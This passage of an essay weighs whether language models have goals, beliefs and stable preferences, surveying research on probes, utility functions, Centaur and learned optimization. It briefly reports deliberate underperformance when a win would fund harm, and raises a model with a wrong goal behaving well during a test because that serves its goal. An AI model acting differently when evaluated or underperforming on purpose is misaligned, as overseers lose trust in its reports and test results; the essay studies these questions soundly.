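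A false belief can also make a goal-directed system fail. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such beliefs in GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids toward a goal square. They trained a probe to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. We often explain people's wrong turns by their false beliefs too.

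But some wrong moves would be right on almost any altered map, so part of the 57.9% is probably due to chance. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map did. In the researchers' preliminary tests, changing the activations at a single layer didn't affect the moves, so they haven't shown that the model uses this map to choose them.

Another of their results is easier to explain by the model's training than by its goal. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

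### Do language models have stable preferences?

If a model wants some things more than others, its choices should fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher one. They allowed for some inconsistency by treating each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

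Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

A utility function can't fit circular preferences, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also helped predict choices in a freer format. When Mazeika and colleagues asked questions such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

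In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) got similar results with investments. Twelve models ranked the options consistently, and all were averse to risk. But changing the order of the options, or adding a third that was clearly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. This matters mostly when the model is close to indifferent, since a small change can then reverse its choice.

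Wording can have large effects too. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models were on average more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt gave pleasure rather than practical use as the reason for buying. Describing the purchase as a special treat had the largest effect. People's choices also depend on such context, so shifting preferences don't make a model unlike a person, but a prediction has to account for the wording as well as the utilities.

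Sometimes the format of the question largely creates the preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the values their choices favored in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could answer "depends" or "equal" to abstract questions about values but had to choose in the dilemmas, the two rankings agreed much better than when every answer was forced. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A model that is forced to choose may therefore appear to have a definite preference when it doesn't.

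Models' estimates of what other people want have a similar problem. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a traveler's tastes and asked how much the traveler would pay for various flights and rooms. If a model's estimates are $400 for one flight and $340 for another, its direct estimate of the difference should be $60. The models' answers were often inconsistent by more than random variation could explain, and no single utility function fitted them.

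The hardest test for the intentional stance is whether preferences predict anything besides more choices of the same kind. We expect people to work harder for a reward they want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models do the same. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4% of its other choices. The researchers then had the models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work for an outcome the model had ranked high beat work for one it had ranked low 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

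Asking the models directly to try hard produced the better text in 76.8% of comparisons, so they could have done better work. They may have given the sponsor no weight because the sponsor existed only in the prompt. Or they may aim to do the assigned task whatever the reward, which would fit Frankish's view that a language model's only desire is to play the chat game.

Other results are less negative. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models worked on a task that earned a donation depended on who would receive the money. But *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in questionnaires than in strategic games. The utilities are real patterns in Dennett's sense,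 since they predict new choices from a short description. They are narrower than a person's desires, though, and we can't assume that a preference found in one setting will guide a model in another.

### Predicting people without explaining them

In *Nature* in 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described Centaur, a language model that predicts human choices. They built it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion parameters, on data from 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialized psychological models did. It also predicted choices well when the story around a task changed, for instance when magic carpets replaced spaceships.

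The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and other critics deny that Centaur explains how people think. People can typically repeat about seven digits from memory, but the critics found that Centaur could recall as many as 256. It could also give reaction times of one millisecond, which no person could achieve. If Centaur's memory worked like ours, it would have similar limits. Even where Centaur predicts people's choices correctly, its 70 billion weights don't explain why people make them. Similarly, we may be able to predict a reasoning model's answers by thinking of it as a careful mathematician, without explaining how it gets them.

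Accurate predictions can still help someone find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products using experts' ratings. Binz and colleagues began with the rule that people pick the product with more favorable ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people sometimes followed the most reliable expert even when the other product had more favorable ratings. A new rule that weighed both considerations predicted the choices about as well as Centaur, and psychologists can read and test the rule.

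### What each description is good for

Describing a system as a search is most useful for predicting the effect of more attempts or a better checker. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts, and the software returns the first answer that a checker accepts. The checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. Of every 10,000 attempts, 200 are right and 98 are wrong but accepted, so an accepted answer has a 67% chance of being right. Allowing more attempts makes the software more likely to return an answer, but that answer still has a 67% chance of being right. If the checker accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, the chance would rise to 95%. We can calculate this without knowing how the model produces each attempt.

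The intentional stance is better for everyday use. If someone asks a model to shorten a contract and mentions that the reader cares most about the payment terms, they can expect the model to keep those terms and cut elsewhere. The search description doesn't predict which clauses the model will keep, and nobody could work it out from the weights. But the preference studies suggest that the intentional stance has a limit, because instructions and context predict a model's behavior better than the tastes it reports in a questionnaire.

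Knowing the mechanism helps most in predicting failures in unfamiliar cases. Someone who knows that the later layers of Leela's network favor safe moves can predict that it will sometimes miss a winning sacrifice, and can look for positions where that is likely. An opponent who assumes that the network wants to win will expect it to play the sacrifice. Mechanism here includes training. A person who knows how often keys lead to progress in games might have guessed that a useless key would distract GPT-OSS-20B.

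### When the inner workings matter

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. AlphaGo's policy network is a good agent by Orseau and colleagues' standard, but whether it is also an optimizer depends on whether its activations carry out this kind of search.

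The difference can matter when conditions change. Suppose two systems learn to leave small mazes in which the exit is always red. One learns which turns usually lead out, and the other learns to search for a route to something red. Both leave every training maze, so describing either as wanting to get out predicts its behavior there perfectly. In a much larger maze with a blue exit and a red chair, the first system will probably get lost, while the second will go efficiently to the chair. The second system is still skilled at searching but has the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned about this kind of failure. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with the wrong goal might even behave well during a test because doing so serves its goal.

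One can reply that the larger maze is itself a behavioral test. Friedman and Duede, who prefer such tests to probes, doubt that even perfect access to a network's internals would show what its goals are. Probe results also depend on the labels researchers choose. When researchers probed a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, they got very different results when they labeled the squares "black" and "white" than when they labeled them "mine" and "yours".

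This is a good argument against relying on internals alone. But nobody can test every maze, and a researcher who suspects that a system is looking for red things knows which maze to try next. MacDermott and colleagues describe a similar limit of their own measure, which shows how well a goal predicts behavior only in the conditions they tested and can give very different scores to two almost identical systems. They expect understanding a network's algorithm could give more reliable results in new conditions, although in 2024 they found behavioral measures more practical.

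How a model reasons matters less when people can check its answers. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, relies on statistical associations nobody understands, and that it seems to work. If reasoning models did the same for mathematics, people could verify their proofs and accept them. Her worry about models that are right for the wrong reasons extends to fields where answers can't be checked this way.

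Bubeck replies that usefulness is the better question. OpenAI wants models that "solve problems that matter", and he has little patience for the objection that a model succeeds only because of some quirk. He also says that the failures Apple's researchers reported came from a training quirk that is absent from OpenAI's models starting with GPT-5.5. His position is hard to fault for a proof that passes Lean, because the proof is correct however the model found it, and a wrong attempt wastes only some computing time. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google is also willing to leave aside what to call the process, but he wants a system that can "apply an algorithm reliably".

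Calling a model reliable is a prediction about cases nobody has checked. Suppose lawyers review a model's summaries of 1,000 contracts and find 990 of them accurate. That is a good reason to trust the next summary if the next contract is similar. But all 1,000 may have followed the same template, with the termination clause near the end. If the model relies on the position of clauses instead of reading them, it will fail on a contract that puts them in a different order. The lawyers can test this by moving a clause, without looking inside the network, but first they have to suspect that the model might rely on position.
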